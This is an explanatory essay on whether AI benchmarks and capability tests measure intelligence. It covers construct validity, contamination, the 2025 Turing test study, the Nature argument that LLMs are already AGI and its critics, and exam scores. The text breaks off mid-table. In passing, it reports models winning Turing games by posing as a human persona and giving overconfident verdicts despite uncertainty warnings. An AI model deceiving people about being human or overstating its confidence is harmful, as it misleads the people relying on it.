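# Do AI benchmarks and capability evaluations measure intelligence? The disagreement among researchers

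## What a test score would have to show

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. Capability evaluation is a broader term for any test of what an AI system can do, including long computer tasks that a system carries out on its own and trials in which experts judge its work. Most of the systems tested today are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and are then usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Many newer LLMs are reasoning models, which have also learned to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

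LLMs now score near the top of most tests built for them, but researchers disagree about whether those scores are evidence of intelligence. Part of the difficulty is much older than LLMs. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote of the intelligence tests of the day that "Intelligence is what the tests test", a line that Mike Brock quotes in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026). The tests gave a number, but nobody could say what it measured. Brock also recalls that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions of intelligence from experts.

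### Two inferences

GSM8K, a popular benchmark, consists of more than eight thousand primary-school mathematics word problems. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, discusses problems of this kind in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. In one of them, slightly reworded, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, and the solver has to work out how many kiwis he has.

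The right answer is 190 (44 + 58 + 88). The usual scoring rule gives a model the point for a final answer of 190, whatever its working, and nothing for 185. The score is accuracy, the fraction of problems with a right final answer, so a model that answers 950 out of 1,000 correctly scores 95%.

A score of 95% on GSM8K describes one system's results on one list of arithmetic word problems. People usually want to infer more from it, in two steps. They first infer that the system can solve such problems in general, including ones with new numbers and new wording. From that capability, they then infer intelligence or understanding. The second step doesn't always follow from the first, since nobody doubts that a pocket calculator can multiply, but hardly anyone calls it intelligent. Someone might also doubt only the first step, agreeing that a machine able to reason through any word problem would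 be intelligent but not believing that 95% on GSM8K shows that ability.

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. But the people who rely on the results care little about any particular mathematics benchmark. They want to know whether the system can do mathematics, because they may let it file their taxes or teach their children.

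### How a score and a capability come apart

Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem for decades, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. A construct is the unobservable quality that a test is meant to measure, such as reasoning or extraversion. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports treating a test score as a measure of the construct. If an arithmetic test words its problems in long, difficult English, for instance, a low score may reflect poor reading, so the test has weak construct validity as a measure of arithmetic.

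*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports experiments in which LLMs struggled with tasks in constructed languages, although the same models had done well on several well-known benchmarks. One had scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible ending for an everyday sentence, and 87.5% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out by common sense what a pronoun refers to. The paper's preferred explanation is that at least some of these benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning that a model can succeed on them without having the ability they are said to test.

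This can happen through contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. A sharp drop at exactly that date is hard to explain unless its training data included many of the older problems or very similar ones, though the later problems might also have been harder.

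A system can also do well on new questions by using a shortcut, a pattern that yields right answers without the ability the test was meant to require. Mitchell describes a neural network, reported in 2018, that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. But it was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared often in the training photographs of malignant lesions and seldom in the others. Its accuracy on those photographs would be a poor guide for a clinic that photographed every lesion with a ruler, or none.

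In these cases the score overstates what the system can do, but a test can also understate it. Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does under particular test conditions. A good swimmer with a broken arm is competent but performs badly. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public conversation at Princeton between Narayanan and Mitchell, Mitchell described how ChatGPT failed to draw a room without an elephant in it and then said that the picture contained no elephant. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out that the chatbot and the image generator were separate programs, so the chatbot had no access to the picture. The exchange is therefore weak evidence about whether the language model could handle the word "without". For the same reason, test results depend partly on the harness, the software that sets a model's tools, memory and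 number of attempts during a test.

### Five views of what would count

Whether a real capability amounts to intelligence depends on what one thinks intelligence is. Researchers' positions on this fall roughly into five groups.

The behavioural view is the most favourable to the machines. Its supporters regard sufficiently broad and flexible performance as good evidence of intelligence, whatever produces it, much as people judge one another by what they say and do. Chen, Belkin and colleagues take this view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026. According to the article's subtitle, the evidence is clear. Because the argument depends on breadth and flexibility, evidence that performance is narrow counts against it. Mitchell offers some, noting that in people skill at one task often predicts skill at similar ones, while LLMs can do advanced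 mathematics and then fail at an elementary problem. Researchers call this pattern "jagged intelligence". How much it weakens the behavioural view depends on how often the failures occur and whether they diminish as models improve.

On the mechanism view, right answers alone can't show intelligence, however many there are, because intelligence depends on how a system produces them. Mitchell often argues this way, and the network that reacted to rulers shows why. She wants AI researchers to copy the people who study babies and animals, who spend years learning to design control experiments that rule out right answers given for the wrong reasons. Evidence from inside a network would also count. Someone can hold this view without having a low opinion of LLMs. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* argues that comparing a model's output with an answer key, or with human performance, is not enough.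 But it concludes from its own experiments that LLMs form abstractions by way of meaning, and so rejects the charge that they are "stochastic parrots", programs that string words together by statistical pattern alone.

François Chollet, a software engineer who has formally defined the idea, is the best-known defender of the learning-efficiency view, which holds that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills and that having many skills is little evidence of it. An LLM that programs well after practising on millions of programming problems has shown a skill. It would show intelligence, in this sense, by learning an unfamiliar kind of task from about as few examples as a person needs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has raised a related worry that current models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". A supporter of this view should change position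 if models came to generalize as well as people on tasks that were new to them, but it is hard to check that a task is new when the training data include much of the internet.

The linguist Emily Bender and the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun hold versions of the grounding view, that understanding requires a connection to the world, a body or other people that text alone does not give. Bender has argued for it with a thought experiment about an octopus that learns to imitate human messages without seeing what they describe. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Mitchell reports that Sutskever holds nearly the opposite view. He argues that a network has to learn about the world that words describe to predict the next word well, so the training forces it to build a model of people and their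 circumstances. Part of this disagreement could be tested. If a system trained only on text coped with unfamiliar physical situations as well as people do, that would be strong evidence against LeCun and Browning's claim. The success of a robot that had learned from cameras and touch would not refute it, because the claim concerns training on language alone. Bender's version is harder to test from outside, because she distrusts fluent output as a sign of understanding.

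The remaining group, which takes the measurement view, holds that a score isn't evidence about intelligence until someone has defined the construct and validated the test. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that this takes a nomological network, a theory of how a construct relates to other constructs and to things one can observe. A theory of reasoning might predict, for example, that scores on logic puzzles rise and fall with scores on planning tasks but hardly at all with recall of trivia. If LLM scores followed the prediction, researchers would have some justification for calling what they were measuring "reasoning", without first having to settle whether reasoning really exists inside the machine.

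Psychologists have statistical methods for extracting a few underlying abilities from many test scores. Kearns shows that when researchers applied such methods to LLMs, the "ability" they extracted was often little more than a stand-in for model size. Kearns built an alternative that treats size and capability separately, and judged it partly by how well its estimates predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the calculation. A supporter of the measurement view would accept accurate predictions of this kind as grounds for the first inference, but those predictions would not settle the second.

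Many researchers combine these views. Mitchell asks for better controls, as a supporter of the mechanism view would, and also thinks it matters that LLMs have no body or desires of their own. Sutskever says LLMs have an understanding of the world but generalise badly. These combinations are consistent, but they make a researcher's verdict on one test a poor guide to their view of the next.

### Five interviews

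In September 2026 the science magazine Undark published Sara Talpos's interviews with five experts on whether AI can match human intelligence. According to Antipov's Russian-language account, *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (2026), the experts could not agree on what intelligence is.

The computer scientist Anima Anandkumar gave the simplest definition of intelligence, as the ability to learn from data and adapt to one's surroundings. Current systems do both, so she sees no reason to deny that they are intelligent, and she thinks it too narrow to judge them only by their likeness to people. Her example was a weather-forecasting system she helped to create, which runs tens of thousands of times faster than traditional methods. She added that such models can already forecast more accurately than conventional methods. The example is well chosen because anyone can check the first inference by comparing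 a forecast with the weather that followed. The second inference is still open to dispute. Anandkumar counts the discovery of complex patterns in nature as intelligence even if a machine does it quite differently from a person, but someone who held the grounding view could accept every forecast and still reject her conclusion.

In the interviews, Mitchell had a more basic doubt, about whether AI systems have the capability at all. Suppose someone with a broken dishwasher follows ChatGPT's advice to press the red button to the left of the door, but finds two red buttons. A person would look the machine over and probably work out which one was meant. Mitchell is not convinced that an AI system could apply its own good advice in an unfamiliar setting. She made a similar point about social skill. Someone who can't repair a car can find a good mechanic, explain the fault and come to an arrangement,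 and she judges current systems to be clearly worse than people at this sort of thing. An experiment could overturn these claims by giving a system a camera and an unfamiliar dishwasher.

Bender said that LLMs show no convincing signs of thought. When people read coherent text, she argued, they automatically assume a mind behind it and supply the meaning from their own knowledge, and they do the same with a chatbot's replies. This makes the abilities of LLMs much harder to assess than it seems. She also objects to the field's name. In her January 2026 article *Artificial Intelligence*, she writes that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate and generate text, and in her account it was a marketing term from its first use in a 1950s funding proposal.

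The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubted that there is a single ability called intelligence. She said people use different skills for different problems, and some of these skills interfere with each other. Trying to reach a particular result quickly, for example, conflicts with exploring for no obvious benefit, as small children do for hours when they drop things and open boxes. If Gopnik is right, the question of whether a high score shows intelligence has no single answer, because the word does not refer to one thing. In a talk reported by the Templeton Foundation, she instead called LLMs a new cultural technology that draws on what people have collectively learned. Mitchell's essay puts writing, the printing press and the library in the same category, and few people would try to measure the intelligence of a library.

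Stephen Downes, who writes a newsletter on learning and technology, complained in *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?* (2026) that the experts mostly took human and machine intelligence to be fundamentally different without showing what makes the difference. He thinks the two are fundamentally the same. If Bender's answer is that people attach meaning to words, he wanted to know how they do it, and he suspected that nobody knows. His complaint doesn't refute Bender, since two processes can differ even if nobody fully understands either. But it does expose a weakness in her position, because without an account of how people attach meaning to words, it is hard to say what a machine would have to do to show that it had done the same.

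### The position at the end of 2026

Better scores have not settled whether benchmarks measure intelligence. In January 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam* introduced a benchmark of very difficult academic questions because LLMs had already passed 90% on MMLU, a widely used exam covering many subjects. Its designers intended it to be the last broad academic test of its kind. Since then, AI systems have largely solved many of the tests that were hard in 2025, and some of their most striking results now come from outside benchmarks. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, a September 2026 newspaper column, Gautam Mukunda noted that OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, in 88 hours, only three years after the company announced that its models were good at primary-school mathematics. The problem concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries one of the million-dollar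 Millennium Prizes.

Mukunda's title suggests this was far from persuading everyone. Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. In June, Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) had reported that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with the main idea coming from the model. It also reported that a new test suggested some newer LLMs were less intelligent than older ones.

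## The Turing test and the claim that human-level AI has arrived

In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the British mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known proposal for judging a machine by its behaviour. He described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine. Both witnesses try to pass as the human. If interrogators can't reliably tell which is which, the machine passes what people now call the Turing test.

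Turing claimed less for the game than its reputation suggests. He thought the question "can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing and offered the game as a replacement. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes, but this was a forecast about computers, and he set no pass mark for intelligence. He also accepted that a machine might lose because it thought differently from a person, so losing would not prove that it couldn't think. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, noted that the word "intelligence" occurs only once in Turing's paper after the title, in a passage about designing the machine.

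Turing considered the objection that a machine might converse well and have no thoughts. He replied that nobody can observe another person's thoughts either, and that people get by on a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He saw no good reason not to extend that convention to a machine that talked as well as a person.

### The experiment of 2025

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full results of an experiment first reported in March 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online workers. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with the witness and an AI system in side-by-side windows for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 rounds, and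 the median conversation was eight messages long.

The experimenters mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, each with two prompts, the written instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The plain prompt instructed the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and included some recent news and the rules of the game. The persona prompt also instructed it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the experimenters included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the plain prompt, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules.

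A system's win rate is the share of its games in which the interrogator picked it over the real person:

| AI witness | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

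With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 185 of 254 games (73%). A score near 50% might only mean that interrogators were not paying attention and guessed at random. The test included ELIZA to check for this, and interrogators rejected it in 77% of its games, so most of them were trying. Inattention also could not explain a score of 73%.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran the test again with fifteen-minute conversations and 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they tested its successor, GPT-5, with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. The extra time did not help people spot the newer systems. The interrogators were still laypeople with no reward for being right, and experts given an hour might do better.

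It is much less clear that the win rate measures intelligence. GPT-4.5 was the same network under both prompts, with the same knowledge and reasoning ability, but its win rate fell from 73% to 36% without the character sketch. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which is a flaw in the win rate as a measure of intelligence, because GPT-4o could write working programs and ELIZA could only rearrange the user's sentences.

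The interrogators' behaviour helps to explain the result. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, which Turing had expected them to do, in only 12%. The reason they gave most often for a verdict was the witness's writing style. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Ignorance was one of the better clues that a witness was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models were winning by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

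Jones and Bergen don't think the models won by superficial tricks alone, because a winning system has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with. This is a fair point, since a program that used slang well but didn't understand what the interrogator had just typed would soon lose. But the model was pretending to be an introverted nineteen-year-old, while the people had received no instructions to play a character. Jones and Bergen allow that those people might have matched the model if they had played the same role.

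### The argument in Nature

Four other academics at the same university drew a much larger conclusion from results like this one. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the experiment) and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. Chen and colleagues argued in Nature in February 2026 that current LLMs already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean the kind of general intelligence that individual people have.

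They assume that humans have general intelligence, and set aside the view that nothing does. They start by informally defining a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They refine this definition by considering clear cases of what has general intelligence (children, average adults and Einstein) and what doesn't (a pocket calculator). They conclude that general intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means competence in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

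The next step in the argument is to drop requirements that people often add. General intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no human has either. It also doesn't require a brain like ours or superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any person's.

The next step is a rule of evidence, which restates Turing's principle of fairness. People infer one another's understanding from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside one another's heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best account for everything observed. If a student solves unfamiliar problems, explains the solutions and corrects a classmate's mistake, the best explanation is usually that the student understands the subject.

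Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest, the Turing-test level, consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at international olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading LLMs had reached the first two tiers, and they didn't require the third because hardly any human reaches it. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced later in 2026 are relevant to the third tier. Chen and colleagues also argue that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, so it would be unfair to deny it to LLMs.

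The argument ranks the Turing test lowest, so it doesn't depend on GPT-4.5's 73%. It depends far more on the olympiads and doctoral-level problems, and on whether such performance is as good a sign of intelligence in a program as in a person. *Turing cycles*, a short philosophical blog post, raises a more basic difficulty. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the Nature article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and colleagues would probably accept this description, since they expect different people to have different profiles of ability. But someone still has to decide which gaps in a profile matter, and their clear cases don't settle that question.

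### Their answers to objections

Much of the article consists of replies to objections, and the replies vary in strength. One of the better ones addresses the charge that LLMs are "stochastic parrots" and so must fail at truly new problems. Chen and colleagues point out that critics keep moving the predicted failure as models improve, and argue that a hypothesis "always predicting failure just beyond current achievements" is dogma and no longer science. This is a good reply to critics who won't specify in advance which problems a stochastic parrot couldn't solve.

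Another objection is that LLMs know only words. The paper answers that language stores knowledge about the world extremely efficiently, and that LLMs use it for tasks that go beyond language, such as suggesting what to test next in biology. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter gave a counterexample in the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). Judges sometimes decide cases for reasons of policy or politics and leave those reasons out of their written opinions. An LLM trained on those opinions will therefore decide cases by doctrine alone, as a law student would. A commenter replied that this looks like ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence, which seems right, since a clever person who had read nothing but opinions would make the same mistake.

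The article responds to the complaint that LLMs "hallucinate", or state falsehoods with confidence, by saying that people have false memories and biases too. One commenter on Daily Nous objected that a philosophy professor can usually tell you roughly where their own knowledge runs out. The commenter expected the professor's warnings to match their actual errors much better than an LLM's warnings would match its own.

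Chen and colleagues reply less convincingly to the objection that children learn concepts from a few examples while LLMs need enormous amounts of text. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true, but most people would call the one-year player more gifted at chess, and on the learning-efficiency view that gift is what "intelligence" means.

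The authors argue that intelligence does not require a body, since people would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, found this hard to square with their own definition. If general intelligence means doing almost everything cognitive that humans do, and some of that involves controlling a body, then it is odd to dismiss the requirement of a body as a bias in favour of humans. The authors could drop the definition and rely on breadth and depth alone, but they would then have to explain why motor skill is not one of the domains that count.

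They grant that LLMs don't form independent goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked a question. A commenter on Leiter Reports argued that the comparison fails for general intelligence. In an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so a general intelligence must be able to decide what is worth doing, and a system that waits for instructions leaves that decision to its user. Another participant replied that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals and return to them after a dead end, and that companies have commercial and safety reasons for not building models with goals of their own. If so, the lack of independent goals may reflect companies' design choices more than the limits of the technology.

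### Block's look-up table

A more basic objection is that behaviour can't establish intelligence at all. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block illustrated this with an imaginary machine. Its programmers write down everything an interrogator could type as an opening message, with one sensible reply to each. For every reply they write down everything the interrogator could type next, again with a sensible reply, and they continue until they have a table covering conversations as long as the test allows. The machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the stored answer. It would pass the Turing test against any interrogator only by looking up stored replies. Block concluded that the only intelligence involved belongs to the programmers.

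The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table. Suppose an interrogator has a trillion (10¹²) sensible things to type at each turn, a modest guess when messages can run to 300 characters. In the five-minute games of 2025, an interrogator typically sent about four messages to each witness, so the table would need (10¹²)⁴ = 10⁴⁸ entries. In the fifteen-minute games, an interrogator sent about eleven, so it would need 10¹³² entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

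Whether this answers Block depends on what the test is for. If passing the test is meant to define intelligence, the size of the table doesn't matter, because a definition has to be right about imaginary cases too. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argued in the comments on Daily Nous that the Nature article's opening definition fails immediately for this reason, and his objection to that definition succeeds.

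But Chen and colleagues mostly treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and for that purpose the size of Block's table matters a great deal. The table is too big to exist, so a real machine that passes the test must use far less storage and produce good replies to conversations that nobody wrote down for it. It must therefore use some general procedure, although we might still not want to call that procedure intelligent. Maudlin answers that LLMs themselves prove that an unintelligent system with good outputs "need not be bigger than the visible universe", but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

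Some defenders of the test have instead replied to Block that the table's answers do display intelligence, but that the intelligence is the programmers'. A good conversation would then still be a sign of a mind somewhere. A commenter on Leiter Reports made a similar argument about LLMs, saying that the intelligence belongs to the people whose writing the software aggregates. This argument fits the table, where a person wrote every reply, better than it fits a model that solves a problem none of those writers had solved.

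### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published a different thought experiment the year before Block's. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters against the rules, copies out other characters as the rules direct, and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing the man doesn't do, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

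According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the machinery, and the whole system of man, rule book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the entire system but still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply respond that one person's head might hold two sets of abilities, so the English speaker's ignorance wouldn't show that the other set lacked understanding. Intuition is also a poor guide here, because a rule book good enough to do the job would be immense and the man might need years for each answer.

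The robot reply is to connect the room to cameras and limbs so that its symbols are linked to things in the world. Searle said that this would only give the man more symbols. People who hold the grounding view tend to think he dismissed the reply too quickly, because they believe a text-only system lacks exactly this causal connection to the world. Others proposed a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the man operating a network of water pipes arranged like those neurons, and argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

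The reply closest to the Nature article is the "other minds" reply, that we know other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so we should judge the machine the same way. Searle thought this confused his question, what understanding consists in, with the question of how we find out whether someone has it. Chen and colleagues restate the other-minds reply without answering this objection. Ali Hasan complained on Daily Nous that their treatment of world models has the same gap. They say that a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, but Searle would say that the room could make such predictions and still understand nothing.

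In his Chinese room argument, Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect, which grants it every capability. He disputes only the inference from capability to understanding, so no benchmark result could count for or against his argument. Someone who accepts it will see a score of 100% as no better evidence of understanding than a score of 50%.

### The replies to the article

Within weeks, Nature printed a critical letter by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). A longer version on Marcus's Substack, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuses Chen and colleagues of confusing good results on known tasks with general intelligence. It argues that AGI originally meant robust competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people have since weakened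 the term to fit what LLMs can do. It cites the definitions of Legg and Hutter and of Hendrycks and colleagues, who turned theirs into a score.

The letter-writers count the absence of persistent goals against LLMs, an objection Chen and colleagues had already answered in their article with the Oracle. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report worthwhile returns. Chen and colleagues had argued that profitability is a possible result of general intelligence, not part of it. Their position seems better, because returns also depend on prices, habits and how firms organise their work. The letter-writers' remark that AI had merely recombined known techniques on some of Paul Erdős's less prominent problems was reasonable in February, but the Navier–Stokes solution and the other proofs of 2026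 have made it out of date.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without, and could do so with photographs they had never seen, but few people would conclude from this that pigeons can reason flexibly. A more recent study asked people and LLMs to rate the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when the material included warnings about uncertainty.

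This is evidence of a difference, and the article's remark that humans also make mistakes doesn't refute it. But the researchers found the difference through behaviour, by giving the models harder cases and watching what they did. A supporter of the behavioural view can accept the harder cases as a better test, and would expect to withdraw the objection if later models learned to hold back when people do. To show that behaviour is insufficient in principle, the critics would need a case in which no further test could reveal the difference.

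The same applies to their warning about the Turing test. They mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges would excuse its mistakes as those of a young foreigner. In 2014 it convinced 10 of 30 judges, which beat the 30% pass mark. The 2025 experiment had a higher pass mark, about 50%, but the systems that passed also needed a persona.

In a second letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objected to treating people and LLMs as two black boxes and comparing their outputs. We don't fully know how human minds work, and we have no explanation of human behaviour that leaves out intelligence. But engineers built LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci considers this a sufficient explanation of what LLMs do, with no need to add intelligence to it. On this view, only behaviour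 that the known mechanism could not fully account for would establish AGI.

The article doesn't answer this directly, because its rule of evidence assumes the symmetry that Vannacci denies. In Johnson's account, though, Leon Bergen says that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems. Knowing that a network was trained to predict text doesn't explain how it finds the next line of a proof. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of neurons, humans would also fail Vannacci's test, but nobody would conclude that they had never been intelligent. Explanations in terms of mechanism and intelligence can both be true of the same thing.

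In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, the writer and researcher Salvaggio (2026) makes a related argument. Engineers designed LLMs to produce language that resembles the work of a thinking person, so it is circular to treat that resemblance as proof of thought. This objection applies very well to the persona prompt, but less well to tasks where success depends on something other than resemblance. Code, for example, either runs or doesn't, so Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

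Maudlin's version is the most careful, and Chen and colleagues had not answered it. He agrees that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but says a sound inference uses all the available information, including where the behaviour came from. A quick glance in a shop is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it would not be enough if you learned that many people had been working hard to make convincing fake fruit. Looking more closely would then be reasonable, not prejudiced. For the same reason, he would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, since it had presumably evolved, than a computer that a large team of engineers had built to give intelligent-seeming answers. The article's own example of an alien talking by radio is about whether intelligence requires a body, so it doesn't answer this objection.

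As an invented example, suppose an intelligent candidate passes an exam nine times in ten. If an unintelligent person without a phone would pass one time in a hundred, a pass multiplies the odds that the person is intelligent by 90 (0.9 ÷ 0.01). If an unintelligent program trained on thousands of similar exams would pass six times in ten, a pass multiplies the odds that the program is intelligent by only 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6). The same mark is strong evidence of intelligence for the person but weak evidence for the program, so it is fair to treat them differently.

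Maudlin goes further. When another commenter asked whether any performance could be good enough to convince him by itself, he said "No, of course not", and cited the look-up table. That doesn't follow from his point about evidence. The table would produce any performance, but it can't be the explanation of a real machine's success, and the remaining explanations don't all predict success at everything. If an unintelligent program's training had included nothing close to a problem, the program would seldom solve it, and its chance of success might drop from six in ten to one in a hundred, as it was for the person.

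## Exams and psychology tests written for people

The bar exam, which American law graduates must pass before they can practise, is the best-known case of researchers giving a machine a test written for people. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Forbes then ran an article saying that GPT-4 beats 90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite the article as an example of journalists carrying benchmark scores to the public.

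GPT-4's reported score was 298 out of 400, and New York passes candidates at 266. Eric Martínez, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, re-examined the result in a 2024 article in the journal Artificial Intelligence and Law. He reproduced the model's score on the multiple-choice part, but he had doubts about the marking of the essays and more serious ones about the percentile. The 90% figure fits the February sitting of the exam in Illinois. Many February candidates have already failed in July, and they score well below the average candidate. Martínez estimated where GPT-4 would rank in other groups:

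| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| July candidates | below 69th percentile | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

So compared with people who went on to become lawyers, GPT-4 was average overall and poor on the essays, which are closer to legal work than the multiple-choice questions are. It still passed, and the correction doesn't establish how meaningful a pass is.

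In the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who study technology and organisations, accept that the bar exam works for people, because the understanding needed to pass it carries over to the job. They argue that a model's pass shows only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions, not that it could counsel a nervous client or use professional judgement when a situation is ambiguous.

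The bar exam doesn't test whether people can counsel a nervous client. Examiners leave this out because they can assume a good deal about people who pass, who have usually spent three years at law school and a lifetime dealing with others. Companies that advertise a model's exam results in law or medicine invite customers to assume the same about a program, without any basis for it. In The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024), experts say the weaknesses of benchmarks are especially worrying when companies advertise results in such fields. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who co-created a benchmark, says in the same article that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken".

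### Humanity's Last Exam

Riemer and Peter were responding to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of very difficult academic questions that appeared in January 2025. Its designers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes by writing questions with short, checkable answers that nobody could quickly find online. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam.

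Contributors had to try each question on several leading LLMs, and only questions that the models failed went to expert reviewers. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. The reviewers reduced these to a public set of 2,500 and a private set for checking whether later models had merely adapted to the public one.

This filter makes the launch scores harder to interpret. Suppose two equally able students each know the answers to a random half of 100 questions. If an examiner keeps only the 50 questions that the first student got wrong, the first student scores zero on the new exam and the second scores about 50%. A new model might likewise beat the models used as filters without being more capable. The effect seems to have been small for HLE, because DeepSeek-R1, which came out too late to be used in the filtering, scored only 8.5% on the text-only questions. HLE's creators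 warn that the launch scores were low partly by design, and that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

The later changes were not small:

| Model | Score on HLE |
|---|---|
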